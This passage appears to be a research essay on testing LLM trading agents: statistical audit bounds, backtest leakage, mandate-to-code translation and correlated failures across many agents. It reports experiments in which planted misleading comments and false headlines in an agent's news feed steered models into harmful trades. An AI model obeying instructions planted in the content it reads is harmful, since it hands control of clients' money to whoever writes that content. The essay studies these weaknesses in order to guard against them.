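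Even that wouldn't establish skill, because all the accounts would trade through the same weeks. If prices happened to rise, a model that tends to bet on rising prices would look skilled in every account. The tester would need to repeat the contest in different market conditions, but Zhang and colleagues point out that nobody can replay a live contest once its dates have passed.

### How many clean tests are enough?

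An auditor often cares less about profit than about whether the agent ever breaks a rule. Suppose a mandate forbids buying a share above the agent's own estimate of its value, and the auditor finds no violations in 100 test decisions. The agent might still break the rule, and the auditor needs to estimate how often.

If the true frequency is *p*, the chance of seeing no violations in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

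*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 100 tests, this gives 2.95%. For larger numbers of tests, it is very close to 3 divided by *n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. An agent that passes all 100 tests could therefore still commit about 300 violations in 10,000 similar decisions.

| Tests with no violation | 95% upper bound | Violations this allows in 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | about 300 |
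| 300 | 0.99% | about 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | about 30 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | about 3 |

The bound is a worst case that the tests can't rule out, and the true frequency may be far lower, or zero. But one violation in 100 tests would raise the bound to about 4.7%.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and that they resemble the decisions the agent will face. The tests aren't independent if the provider returns a stored answer to a repeated question or if the agent remembers earlier tests. Repeating a single calm market a hundred times shows how consistent the agent is in that market, but tells the auditor almost nothing about how it would act in a crash. To support a claim about trading in general, the auditor has to draw the test markets from the same mix of conditions that the agent will trade in.

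The auditor must also decide what counts as a violation before looking at the results, and must be able to recognise every one. An average rate doesn't show when violations happen, and 300 in one afternoon could empty an account that might lose little if they were spread over a year.

### When the model changes without notice

All these figures apply only to the system that was tested. A provider can replace a model, change its default settings or move it to different hardware while keeping the name that the agent's software uses. If nobody tells the client, this is a *silent update*. The 100 clean tests were then run on a system that is no longer trading, so the 3% bound no longer applies, even though the mandate and the agent's own code have not changed.

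The effect could be small or very large. In Saxena and colleagues' market, replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini 3 Flash would have changed almost nothing. Replacing o3-mini with GPT-5 Mini, a later small model from the same company, would have lowered the average price from 430 to 61. The client might welcome that change, but every forecast based on the old agent's behaviour would be wrong.

A client can reduce this risk by using a dated version of the model, if the provider offers one, or by running an open model on their own machines, where nobody else can replace it. Otherwise they can run a fixed set of tests every day. If an update raises the violation rate from near zero to 5%, a daily set of 59 independent tests has a 95% chance of catching at least one violation on the first day. Having the same chance after a rise to 1% takes about 300 tests.

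A daily check can also compare ordinary trades with those from before the suspected update, but the tester has to know how often repeated runs of the old version gave different answers. Two runs of GPT-5.2 in the Bitcoin test agreed on 88% of days, so an 87% match between today's answers and last month's would not show that the model had changed. For Gemini 3 Pro, 40% agreement would be normal, and the tester would need many more repeats to distinguish an update from the model's usual inconsistency.

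## Can an agent be tested before it trades?

A fund usually starts testing a trading system with a backtest, which runs the system on past prices chronologically. For a rule-based algorithm, the backtest reliably shows which orders the program would have placed at the time, though any profit may have been luck.

A backtest may not even show which orders a language-driven agent would place in live trading, because the model may have read about the test period during training and a second run may produce different trades. A profit also doesn't show that the agent followed its mandate. In a rising market, an agent told to follow a value strategy could have an excellent backtest if it instead bought whatever had gone up most.

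### What the model may remember

*Leakage* occurs when the system under test receives information from after the simulated date. Some leakage comes through the data. If a company corrects its March accounts in June, a backtest that supplies the corrected figures in April gives the agent information no trader had then. Developers can prevent this by recording when each item became available. However, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* that none of the 14 studies they could assess on this point fully documented these times.

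Leakage through the model itself is harder to stop. The data used to train a model in 2024 includes accounts of the crash of March 2020 and the recovery that followed. If a backtest has the model trade in February 2020, its decisions may still draw on those accounts, even if every article in its news feed is correctly dated.

Developers can check for this problem or reduce it, but each method has a weakness. They can ask the model to recall old prices, but failing to answer one question doesn't prove that the model lacks the information. They can also hide names and dates. Darmanin and Vella (2025), in *Language Model Guided Reinforcement Learning in Quantitative Trading*, did this with news for a test covering 2018 to 2020, using GPT-4o Mini, a model from 2024. But as Xu and colleagues point out, the context can still identify the episode. A headline about an electric-car maker whose chief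 executive wants to take it private points to Tesla in August 2018, even without the name.

Masking can still change the conclusion of a test. *From Knowing to Doing* applies masking to Chinese shares over 2024–2026 and separates stock-picking from gains from the market as a whole. With both steps in place, most agents showed little or no skill at choosing shares, according to a newsletter's account of the benchmark (algorithmictoken, 2026, *Strategy Lab #5 — Can LLM Agents Actually Trade?*).

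Standard statistical checks don't catch leakage. Gençay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, built a strategy that deliberately used future information. Its Sharpe ratio (average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of returns) was 35, while 2 would be excellent for a fund. The strategy still passed two widely used tests for overfitting. Those tests estimate whether a result could be luck after a developer has tried many strategies, and this result came from future information rather than luck.

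### One history and many choices

A backtest follows one path of prices, so its trades are not independent evidence. If an agent opens 50 positions on a day when everything rises, they mostly record the same event. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* therefore uses the market day as its unit of evidence. Treating each position as independent made the paper's margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow. Since margins shrink with the square root of the sample size, 600 positions provided only about as much evidence as 100 independent ones.

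The developer's choices add a second problem. *FinMem*, a well-known early agent, has a setting for how much risk to take, and Xu and colleagues note that its developers chose the one with the highest return in the test period itself. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that FinMem's 23.26% gain on Microsoft shares became a 22.04% loss in a retest that changed the dates slightly and included trading costs.

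Trading costs alone can determine the outcome for an agent that trades often. If buying and then selling costs 0.1% of the money invested, an agent that does both every trading day pays about 25% of that money a year. Xu and colleagues cite a one-year reproduction of the agent system TradingAgents on five stocks, in which costs cut the Sharpe ratio from 0.43 to 0.22.

A third choice is which shares to include. A developer who picks today's prominent companies leaves out those that have since gone bankrupt or left the exchange, which is called *survivorship bias*. A subtler example is an agent called FinCon, whose developers required more than 800 news articles per company across the training and test periods combined. The selection therefore depended partly on news published after the test began. Nobody has estimated how much this changed FinCon's returns.

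### What published tests report

Xia and colleagues counted how often studies disclose these basics. The first edition of their survey, from May 2026, mapped 77 studies, of which 19 had agents that output trading actions and were tested in a closed loop, meaning that each action affected the account the agent saw next. They have since added 61 more studies of this kind:

| What the study reports | First 19 studies | Next 61 studies | All 80 |
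|---|---|---|---|
| A split between development and test data that respects time | 2 | 48 | 50 |
| Transaction costs | 1 | 46 | 47 |
| How it chose shares and handled survivorship | 1 | 47 | 48 |
| How and when orders trade | 11 | 36 | 47 |

In the first group, 5% of studies reported transaction costs, compared with 75% in the second group, only months later. Some of that difference may be real improvement, but Xia and colleagues warn against treating differences between the groups as a trend, because they searched several databases for the first group and only one for the second, and checked their coding of the first group more thoroughly.

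A study can also mention costs without accounting for them properly. Xu and colleagues reviewed 18 studies using a stricter standard, under which every relevant experiment had to include a commission and at least one other cost, such as the gap between buying and selling prices. Of the 14 studies the standard applied to, seven reported something about costs, but none met it. None of the 14 studies assessed on choice of shares reconstructed which companies were available at the time or dealt with those that later disappeared.

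Xu and colleagues chose their sample by hand, and many of its systems date from 2023 and 2024, so it doesn't represent the field today. A client reading a backtest can still use their criteria as questions for the developer.

### Prices the model has never seen

The most direct way to prevent a model from relying on remembered prices is to test it on prices from after its training data ends. *StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 models $100,000 each in simulated money to trade 20 large US companies from 3 March to 30 June 2025. Every morning for 82 trading days, each agent received opening prices, its holdings, its recent actions and up to five news articles per company. It could request more data on specific companies before deciding what to buy or sell. The researchers ran each model three times and averaged the results.

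StockBench replays recent history rather than running live, so whether a model has already seen the four-month test period depends on what its developers put in the training data. The Qwen3 models it tests are versions from July 2025, after the period had ended. The training data of models released since then may cover those months as well as it covers 2020.

Eight of the 13 models made more than an investor who buys equal amounts of all 20 shares and holds them, although the paper's abstract concludes that most models struggle to beat this investor. The investor made 0.4%, while the top model, Qwen3-235B-Think, made 2.5%. All 13 models also had smaller maximum drawdowns than the investor's 15.2%.

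But the margins are too small to show much about skill. Kimi-K2, which StockBench ranks first once risk is included, averaged a return of 1.9% with a standard deviation of 1.7 points. If that is the spread across its three runs, the 95% interval for its average is roughly −2% to 6%, which includes the passive investor's 0.4%. Changing the number of shares on offer made a larger difference than Kimi-K2's lead over the passive investor. It lost 4.6% with five shares to choose from and gained 3.2% with ten.

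In a live test, an agent can't have seen the later prices in its training data because they don't exist yet when it decides. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) ran agents for 50 days in stock markets and prediction markets, where people bet on events. Agents that did well in one kind of market didn't reliably do well in the other, and a model's score on general chatbot rankings was a poor guide to its returns. Another benchmark, Agent Market Arena, tests different agent designs on the same live inputs for shares and cryptocurrencies. It measures returns without transaction costs, according to *CLQT* (2026), a benchmark that includes them.

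Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026) describe one such test in *FIDES-Live*. They work for DGrid AI, the company behind the test. From 30 September 2026, ten models each managed $10,000 in simulated money at live cryptocurrency prices, making a decision every 15 minutes. Over the first seven-day session, GPT-4.1 mini lost 0.16% and GPT-5.4 lost 0.89%. GPT-4.1 mini's account finished 70% in cash and GPT-5.4's 27%, so the smaller loss may only mean that less money was at risk. Tian and colleagues don't claim that the returns measure skill.

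A live test long enough to measure an agent's skill would take longer than the model stays in use. Suppose an agent beats the market by an average of 5 percentage points a year, and the yearly gap between its return and the market's has a standard deviation of 10 points. After *n* years, the expected average gap is 5 points and its standard error is 10/√*n*, so the expected gap reaches twice the standard error after 16 years. In an 82-day test, the expected total advantage would be 1.6 points, with a standard error of 5.7.

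Longer backtests cover more kinds of market, but they also include years the model has read about. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* that over longer periods agents were too cautious when markets rose and too aggressive when they fell. Remembering those years would normally improve an agent's results, so a bad result in a long backtest is more convincing than a good one.

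### Tests that need no correct answer

A tester can check whether an agent's order changes as it should when the input changes, even though nobody knows the right order for a value investor to place on a given morning. Software engineers call this check *metamorphic testing* and use it for programs whose correct output is unknown. It works on invented markets, so it doesn't need years of unseen prices. It also directly tests whether the agent follows its mandate, which measuring profit does not do.

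Some changes should make no difference:

- **Paraphrase the mandate.** "Buy companies that trade below what they are worth" should lead to the same orders as "Buy undervalued companies".
- **Rename the company.** If the accounts and prices stay the same, an invented name should produce the same order, unless the mandate tells the agent to use what it knows about the company.
- **Add irrelevant text.** A paragraph about the weather at the company's headquarters shouldn't move the order.

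Others should change the order in a known way. If the price falls and nothing that affects the value changes, a value investor should buy at least as readily as before. This is one step along a response curve, and the tester only has to check its direction. If the company splits each share in two, every price and per-share figure halves and the agent's holding doubles, so the agent should order twice as many shares.

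A paraphrase can accidentally change the meaning of an instruction, as when "up to a third" becomes "a third", so someone other than its author should check it. A sudden price fall in a test can itself be evidence of bad news, so an agent that hesitates to buy may be reasoning well. To avoid giving that signal, the tester can build two complete price histories, one lower than the other throughout, and use the same company accounts with both.

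Zhang and colleagues give reason to expect failures. They report that a slight shift in an indicator or in a prompt's wording can abruptly flip a model's action. A flip may be justified if the indicator crossed a threshold, but not if the prompt was reworded without changing its meaning.

### A worked test plan

Suppose a client wants to test an agent whose mandate is "You are a value investor. Buy undervalued companies and sell overvalued ones." The tester invents 200 market states, with the price below a reasonable estimate of value in some and above it in others. Each state combines a real company's name with made-up figures and gives the agent enough cash to buy and enough shares to sell.

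The agent decides twice on each original state and once on each of four altered versions, making 1,200 decisions in total. The second run on the originals is the baseline, because a paraphrase matters only if it changes the agent's decisions more often than repetition does.

The tester fixes the pass criteria in advance. For changes that shouldn't matter, disagreement may exceed the repeat run's by less than 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. For a 10% price cut, at least 30 decisions must move towards buying (from sell to hold, say, or from hold to buy) and no more than 10 towards selling. These results are invented to show how the plan works:

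| Change | Decisions that differ from the first run | Extra disagreement (upper bound) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (repeat run) | 20 of 200 | – | Baseline |
| Paraphrased mandate | 28 of 200 | 4 points (9.3) | Pass |
| Invented company name | 44 of 200 | 12 points (17.9) | Fail |
| Irrelevant paragraph | 22 of 200 | 1 point (6.0) | Pass |
| Price 10% lower | 46 towards buying, 6 towards selling | – | Pass |

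The upper bound is the extra disagreement plus 1.645 standard errors. For the paraphrase, the two rates are 14% and 10%, and the standard error is

√(0.14 × 0.86/200 + 0.10 × 0.90/200) = 0.032

or 3.2 points, which gives 4 + 1.645 × 3.2 = 9.3. This is an approximation that treats the two sets of decisions as independent. The limit of 10 for the price cut comes from the repeat run as well, because about half of its 20 random changes would go towards selling.

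Suppose that 35 of the 44 decisions that changed in the failed test moved away from buying once the real name was removed. Random changes would split about evenly, with less than a one in a thousand chance of a split this uneven. So the real name was making the agent buy, either because the model learned in training how the shares performed or because it favors the company. The developer could remove names from the market report and repeat the test, or the client could decide to accept the agent's preference for the company and write that into the mandate.

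The price test also guards against an agent that always holds, which would pass the other three tests perfectly. A fuller plan would compare order sizes too, because an agent that bought 1,000 shares under one wording and 10,000 under another would count as agreeing here.

An agent can pass every input-change test and still trade badly. If it consistently values companies at twice what they are worth, its orders will still stay the same under every paraphrase and respond correctly to every price cut. These tests can expose an agent that doesn't follow its mandate, but a client can't use them to judge whether the mandate is worth following. They also don't show whether deliberate deception, such as a planted false headline, would fool the agent, which needs a separate test.

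### Turning the mandate into code

A client can avoid much of this testing by having the model write a program before trading starts, then running the program without the model. The program is a rule-based algorithm, so chance plays a role only when the model writes the code.

The program can't use the model's training data when it trades, but the model could have used it when writing the program. If that data showed technology shares doing well in the test period, the model may have written a rule that favours them. A backtest on those years would still overstate how well the program is likely to perform, so the client should test on later data here too.

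The larger risk is that the program doesn't follow the instruction. The original FIDES study, by the DGrid AI researchers, examined 40 strategies generated by language models. As Tian and colleagues describe it, the study checked whether each strategy's code matched its description, whether the implementation was sound, and whether claims about the strategy matched its results on historical data from outside the development period. A strategy can fail any one of these checks and pass the others. For example, the code might match the description of a strategy billed as low-risk, but the strategy could then have a 40% drawdown. The checks are useful, but 40 strategies is a small sample. Even if all 40 had passed, the true failure rate could have been as high as 7%.

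Wang, Wang and He (2026), in *MintEval*, measured the translation step on a larger scale. They generated 800 trading programs from standard building blocks and had a language model describe each one in a trader's casual language. Other models then wrote programs from those descriptions. The researchers ran each original and its new version on two years of Bitcoin prices and compared their target positions every 15 minutes, ignoring periods when both targets were zero.

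Comparing positions avoids the problem with profit, because a translation error that happens to make money still counts as an error. The table shows the results for 200 of the tasks:

| Model | Identical behaviour | At least 90% the same | Ran, but less than 90% the same | Didn't run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 57.5% | 15.0% | 27.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 8.5% | 15.0% | 71.0% | 5.5% |
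| Claude Haiku | 4.0% | 9.5% | 82.0% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.5% | 1.5% | 61.5% | 36.5% |

The failures in the fourth column are the dangerous ones because the program runs and the backtest produces a plausible chart, but the client gets no warning that it tested a different strategy from the one they described. In one such failure, a stop-loss (a rule that sells after a certain fall) measured the fall from the latest price instead of the purchase price. Another program was supposed to buy when the price rose above its recent high, but it included the current price in that high, so it could never buy.

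The smaller models usually interpreted the instruction correctly. When Wang and colleagues gave them a menu of building blocks, the models picked the right ones about 94% of the time. But even when the models identified every block correctly, 79% of the programs they wrote behaved differently from the original more than 10% of the time. The models made most of their errors when writing rules that depend on what happened earlier, such as the price at which a trade began.

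Opus 5.5 might do better or worse on real instructions. The descriptions came from a language model and may be easier for other models to follow than a trader's own message. Wang and colleagues also used Opus 5.5 to help write the library of strategies, which may have favoured it. But the test may also understate its ability, because some mismatches may come from ambiguous descriptions rather than bad code.

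### Who checks the code?

A client who can't read code may ask a second model to review it. Wang and colleagues tried this with a reviewer built on Claude Sonnet 4. It accepted all 55 of Opus 5.5's silent failures and all 120 of GPT-5.4-mini's that it examined. It did reject all seven programs that the researchers had paired with an instruction for a different strategy, so it could recognise a wrong strategy even though it missed mistakes in implementing the right one.

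This casts doubt on more optimistic results. The reviewer's instructions came from *QuantCode-Bench* (Khoroshilov, Chernysh and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on 400 descriptions of real strategies from sites such as Reddit and TradingView. The best models wrote programs that ran, traded and looked right to the reviewer for 70–76% of the descriptions at the first attempt and 95–98% after repairs. Given Wang and colleagues' evidence, some of these programs probably behave differently from their descriptions.

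Comparing programs from several models isn't a full substitute either. In *SysTradeBench* (2026), 61.8% of first attempts passed every check, and repeated repairs led different models to nearly identical code. If the models all misread the instruction in the same way, comparing their programs won't reveal the error. The paper still recommends that human specialists review critical strategies.

A narrower language leaves less room for mistakes. *Designing Trading Strategies with LLMs* (2025) has the model translate instructions for exchange-traded funds into a small language made for trading rules. Software then converts the translation into ordinary code. The model's translation matched the intended logic 95.3% of the time. A small language is also easier for a client to read, but it can't express a strategy that its designers didn't anticipate.

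### Turning the mandate into a reward

The other option is to write the mandate as a reward and train an objective-driven algorithm to maximise it. Take the instruction, "Grow my savings, but avoid big losses." A developer might write this as

reward = annual return − *k* × (maximum drawdown beyond 10%)

Suppose one strategy returns 12% with a drawdown of 25%, and another returns 8% with a drawdown of 10%. The first scores 12 − 15*k* and the second scores 8. They tie when *k* is about 0.27, so the client gets the riskier strategy if the developer sets *k* to 0.2 and the safer one if the developer sets it to 0.3.

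The instruction doesn't specify which is right, but the formula makes that omission clear, so the developer can ask the client whether 4 points of return are worth an extra 15 points of drawdown. Agreeing on *k* provides the measure that the plain-language mandate lacked. The danger is that the developer, or a language model acting as one, picks a number without asking the client.

Systems that combine language models with reinforcement learning don't necessarily do this. In Darmanin and Vella's system, the language model analyzes a share once a month and recommends betting on a rise or a fall, with a confidence score from 1 to 3. The software combines these into a number between −1 and 1, which it shrinks when the model's word choices suggest uncertainty. The trading algorithm receives that number alongside its usual market data.

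The reward is unchanged, so the algorithm can learn to follow the language model's advice, discount it or ignore it, depending on which yields the most reward in training. Darmanin and Vella report better returns and lower risk than the same algorithm without advice. Better performance may be a good reason to use the system, but it doesn't ensure that the algorithm follows a client's mandate. The results also come from 2018–2020, and GPT-4o Mini may be able to recall those years despite the masking.

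### Rules the customer approves

Some products require the user to approve a generated strategy before it trades. CrossTrade's *Vibe Coding Trading Strategies Needs a Verification Loop* describes the company's own service for futures traders, in which a model writes a strategy and the trading platform compiles and backtests it before the user decides. These steps would catch code that doesn't run and let the user stop a strategy they dislike, but a silent failure would still compile and produce a normal-looking backtest.

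*Vibe-Trading* (Wu, Li and Huang, 2026) presents a research framework with a stronger safeguard. The model can write the strategy logic but can't change the software that calculates trades, costs and returns, so it can't improve a backtest by changing how the test works. For live trading, the user sets hard limits on which assets the agent may trade, order size, total exposure, leverage and daily activity, and decides when the agent's permission expires. The software checks every order against these limits, which are never loosened because of a good backtest. They limit the damage a mistranslated strategy can do, but they don't correct the strategy.

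A customer can only approve a strategy meaningfully if they can see what it will do. Suppose the instruction is "sell if the price falls 10%". The customer might mean 10% below the purchase price, below the highest price since then, or below the previous day's close. A short invented price history separates the three readings:

| | Day 1 (buy) | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
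| Price | $100 | $120 | $114 | $108 | $99 | $90 |
| 10% below purchase price | | | | | | Sell |
| 10% below highest price | | | | Sell | | |
| 10% below previous close | | | | | | |

Under the last reading, the program never sells, because no single day's fall reaches 10%. A customer who couldn't find the difference in the code could point to the right row in seconds. A product could show the customer a dozen such examples to approve, chosen to distinguish the likely readings, and then run the finished program on the same prices to check that it places the approved orders.

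## What happens when many such agents trade in one market?

In a backtest or an invented price history, the agent's orders don't change the prices it sees next, which is a fair simplification for one small account. An agent that sells 300 shares after a worrying headline may be taking a sensible precaution for its client, and it barely moves a large company's share price. But if 400 agents read the headline and each sells 300 shares within a few minutes, the market has to absorb 120,000 shares. The price falls, which may lead agents that ignored the headline to sell too.

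An auditor could test each of these agents thoroughly and still miss the danger they pose together. A response curve shows what one agent does at each price, but not what prices will result when all the agents trade. Those prices depend partly on *correlated errors*, mistakes that several agents tend to make at the same time, for example because they share a model, a prompt or a news source. They also depend on how quickly other traders buy what the agents sell.

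### The flash crash of 2010

Markets had this problem long before language models. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, fell by almost 1,000 points, or about 9%. Most of the drop happened within minutes, and the index soon recovered much of it.

According to the account US regulators published that September, a rule-based algorithm started the sequence. An investment firm was using it to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs trade within fractions of a second, bought contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the 9% rule required faster selling. The exchange's software then paused trading in the futures for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

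By this account, the selling program followed its rule. A test on historical data would have shown it selling the intended 9% of the volume, because the volume in the data wouldn't have reacted to its sales. The causes are still disputed, and US prosecutors later charged a British trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with manipulating the same futures market.

### Counting independent agents

A large crowd of traders can price a share well even if each of them judges it badly, because their errors partly cancel out. Suppose *N* agents estimate a share's value, their errors all have variance σ², and the correlation between any two agents' errors is ρ (rho). The variance of their average error is

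σ²(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) / *N*

If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and the variance is σ²/*N*, so it shrinks steadily as the crowd grows. If ρ is above zero, the crowd is only as accurate as a smaller number of independent agents:

effective number = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin and colleagues, 2026) applied this formula to language models. In a prediction market, prices serve as a forecast of which answer is right. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and each offered one true and one false answer. The researchers measured the error correlations by having small open models from four families answer the questions separately.

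Two copies of the same model had an average error correlation of 0.679. Ten copies therefore count as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.679), or about 1.4 independent agents. For models from different families, the correlation was 0.396, which makes ten agents worth about 2.2. Larger crowds hardly help:

| Correlation of errors | 10 agents | 100 agents | Unlimited agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 | 100 | Unlimited |
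| 0.396 (different models) | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.679 (same model) | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The limit in the last column is 1/ρ. The researchers ran betting markets with 5, 10, 20 and 40 copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The markets chose the right answer 66–70% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy answering alone, so adding copies brought no visible benefit. The researchers conclude that a ten-agent market fails to match a single agent, but the margins of error overlap.

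For copies of one model, ρ largely reflects how repeatable the model's answers are. If a model always gives the same answer to the same question, all its copies are right or wrong together, and any number of them counts as one. This consistency makes a single agent easy to test but a crowd less useful. When Begin and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3, the correlation between copies rose from 0.54 to 0.85.

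*Preference optimisation*, a stage of training that pushes a model towards the kind of answer that raters prefer, had a similar effect. It raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in an 8-billion-parameter version of the open model Tulu 3, and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a 70-billion-parameter version.

Giving ten agents different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without a clear loss of accuracy. Different mandates might also make trading agents more independent. But I wouldn't apply the 1.4 figure to a stock market, because the models were small and questions about misconceptions may lead many models to the same wrong answer. The formula also gives every agent equal weight, whereas a trader with more money has more influence on a price. A regulator who wanted to use the formula for a real group of agents would have to measure ρ from those agents'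 decisions.

### Agents from different companies

Trading agents that are copies of one model may make the same mistakes. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* that using models from several companies instead may not help much.

They divide each agent's order into two parts. One is proportional to the gap between the share's value and its price, and pushes the price towards the value. The other is everything else, such as a reaction to a recent trend or to an analyst's opinion. If σ² is the variance of this second part and ρ its average correlation between agents, the variance of the average across *N* agents is

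(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ²

This is the earlier variance formula rearranged. The first term shrinks as more agents join, but the second, which Ross and colleagues call a risk floor, stays the same.

The floor was measured by giving seven models the same 64 market scenarios, which varied in price gap, trend, volatility and analysts' views. The comparison used each model's average order over five answers per scenario, minus the part that the price gap explained. The variance for one model was 0.021 and the floor was 0.010, so even an unlimited number of agents drawn from these models would count as only about 2.1 independent ones.

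The remainders were more alike in more capable models. Across the 21 possible pairs of the seven models, a pair's average score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, accounted for 58% of the variation in how strongly the two models' remainders correlated. Scores from Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers, accounted for 47%. Whether both models came from the same company made no statistically significant difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that using more providers doesn't address the main cause of correlated failures.

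The study has too few same-company pairs to rule out an effect of the provider. Its appendix lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them include only three such pairs. The 21 pairs also reuse the same seven models, which makes the link with capability less certain than the reported significance suggests. A shared remainder isn't always an error, because two good traders might both react to an analyst's view for sound reasons. Begin and colleagues' results suggest that mixing models helps somewhat, but a fund that uses agents from four companies shouldn't assume it is getting four independent opinions.

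Ross and colleagues then put the agents in a simulated market for one share, alongside traders who bought and sold at random. Over 100 rounds, the share's value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. Each market used one of three models, and the agents received a noisy estimate of the value. The price stayed closer to the value as agents replaced more of the random traders. Agreement between agents helped here because their shared view was correct. When all the traders were language models, the average gap between price and value was between $1.33 and $2.10.

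In a further experiment, every agent also saw eight comments each round claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high and that they should trade on a lower figure. When all the traders were language models, the average gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as in the baseline market. The share of orders that pushed the price towards the value fell from 100% under neutral comments to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 under the misleading ones.

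Sonnet, the most capable of the three models, did worst. This fits the paper's title, but three models are too few to establish a trend. The comments also told the agents how to trade, so the experiment partly measures whether a model follows instructions in its news feed. No market contained more than one model, so the experiment doesn't test whether a mixture would have resisted better.

### Less herding than professionals

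Hansen and Lee (2025) reached a more reassuring result in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve staff working paper. They repeated a 2009 experiment in which 32 finance professionals in London traded an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each trader had a private signal about the value that was right 70% of the time. Traders acted one at a time and could see earlier trades, and a formula adjusted the price after each trade.

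A trader who *herds* ignores the private signal and copies the majority of earlier trades. In the first version of the experiment, the price fully reflected earlier trades, so following one's own signal was always best. In the second, the price reacted only weakly, so herding sometimes paid. The table compares the professionals with the average of four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro):

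| Behaviour | Professionals, version 1 | Models, version 1 | Professionals, version 2 | Models, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought on a good signal and sold on a bad one | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Made the same trade whatever the signal | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% |

The 9% of cases weren't herding either, because the models traded against the majority in all of them. Hansen and Lee suggest that wider use of such models could lead to fewer price bubbles.

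The models avoided herding mainly because they gave little weight to what other traders did. In nearly two-thirds of their explanations, they calculated the asset's value from their own signal alone, as 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one. This cost them money in the second version, where they never herded even though herding was the better choice in over a third of decisions. Once the researchers told them when herding would be profitable, the agents herded in 47% of decisions and their average earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. A firm that tunes its agents for profit might therefore bring herding back.

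These results are compatible with those of Ross and colleagues because agents can make the same mistake without copying each other. Suppose eleven agents each follow a signal that is right 70% of the time. If the signals are independent, the majority is wrong about 8% of the time. If all eleven agents receive the same signal, they are all wrong 30% of the time. No agent herds in either case. Hansen and Lee gave each trader a separate signal and explicitly left out the risk that many traders rely on the same model. In Ross and colleagues' misinformation experiment, all the agents read the same comments.

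Hansen and Lee's data contain an example of a correlated error. The signals were originally white for good news and blue for bad. When the researchers changed them to red for good and green for bad, Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought on bad news and sold on good news in every decision, although its instructions explained the colours. A market made up of such agents would have had no herding, but none of the trades would have been correct. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved much the same whatever the colours, so this fault may be disappearing.

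### Fifteen published designs

If many agents may fail together, it matters whether anything outside the model can stop them. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) used a checklist called FARSIGHT to examine 15 published designs for language-driven agents and related systems. Two experts rated each paper on whether its design could anticipate a crash, react quickly, contain losses and recover, and on how well it was protected against manipulation.

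No design received full credit for any of the four crash measures, and 39 of the 60 ratings were for no credit. None of the papers described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model, and that wait can be long. TradingAgents, a popular system from the sample, took more than four minutes to make one decision even in its fastest configuration. No paper described both recording a news item's source and confirming the item with a second source.

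A paper may omit a control that the software has, so Wang and Saxena also checked the seven designs with published code. None of the seven enforced a stop-loss or a position limit outside the model. Four lacked a component that their paper or documentation described. For example, QuantAgent's paper describes a risk-monitoring agent and a stop-loss, but its published code contains neither.

These are research prototypes, and none of the seven releases can send an order to a broker. An executor with proper limits might come later, when someone connects the code to a real account. The findings therefore show that a developer who copies one of these designs has to add the limits, but not that commercial agents lack them. Wang and Saxena point out that rules already require such controls for conventional trading algorithms. The ratings also involve judgement. When a language model applied the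 same checklist to the papers, it disagreed with the experts on 53% of the individual ratings.

### Three models read a false headline

Wang and Saxena next tested how agents respond to false news. They gave three models a position of 300 shares and an unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company's accounts. GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of cases, and DeepSeek-v4-flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time. When they sold, they sold all or nearly all of the shares.

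Selling everything on one unconfirmed report is a strong reaction, but it may be defensible for a single account. The report could be true, and a cautious investor might prefer to sell first and check later. An auditor looking at one agent might well approve the trade.

The researchers also replayed four hoaxes that had moved real share prices. The table shows how often each model sold:

| False report | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek-v4-flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
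|---|---|---|---|
| Press release about the company Emulex (2000) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Message from the Associated Press's hacked Twitter account (2013) | Rarely | 99% | 96% |
| Report of an explosion at the Pentagon (2023) | Rarely | 99% | 90% |
| Message from a fake Eli Lilly account (2022) | 0% | 25% | 97% |

Luna usually held its shares after the second and third reports and wrote that the news needed confirmation, so a market with some Luna agents would have been safer in those two cases. But the models from all three companies made the same mistake every time on the Emulex release, which had cost Emulex shareholders $2.2 billion in 16 minutes.

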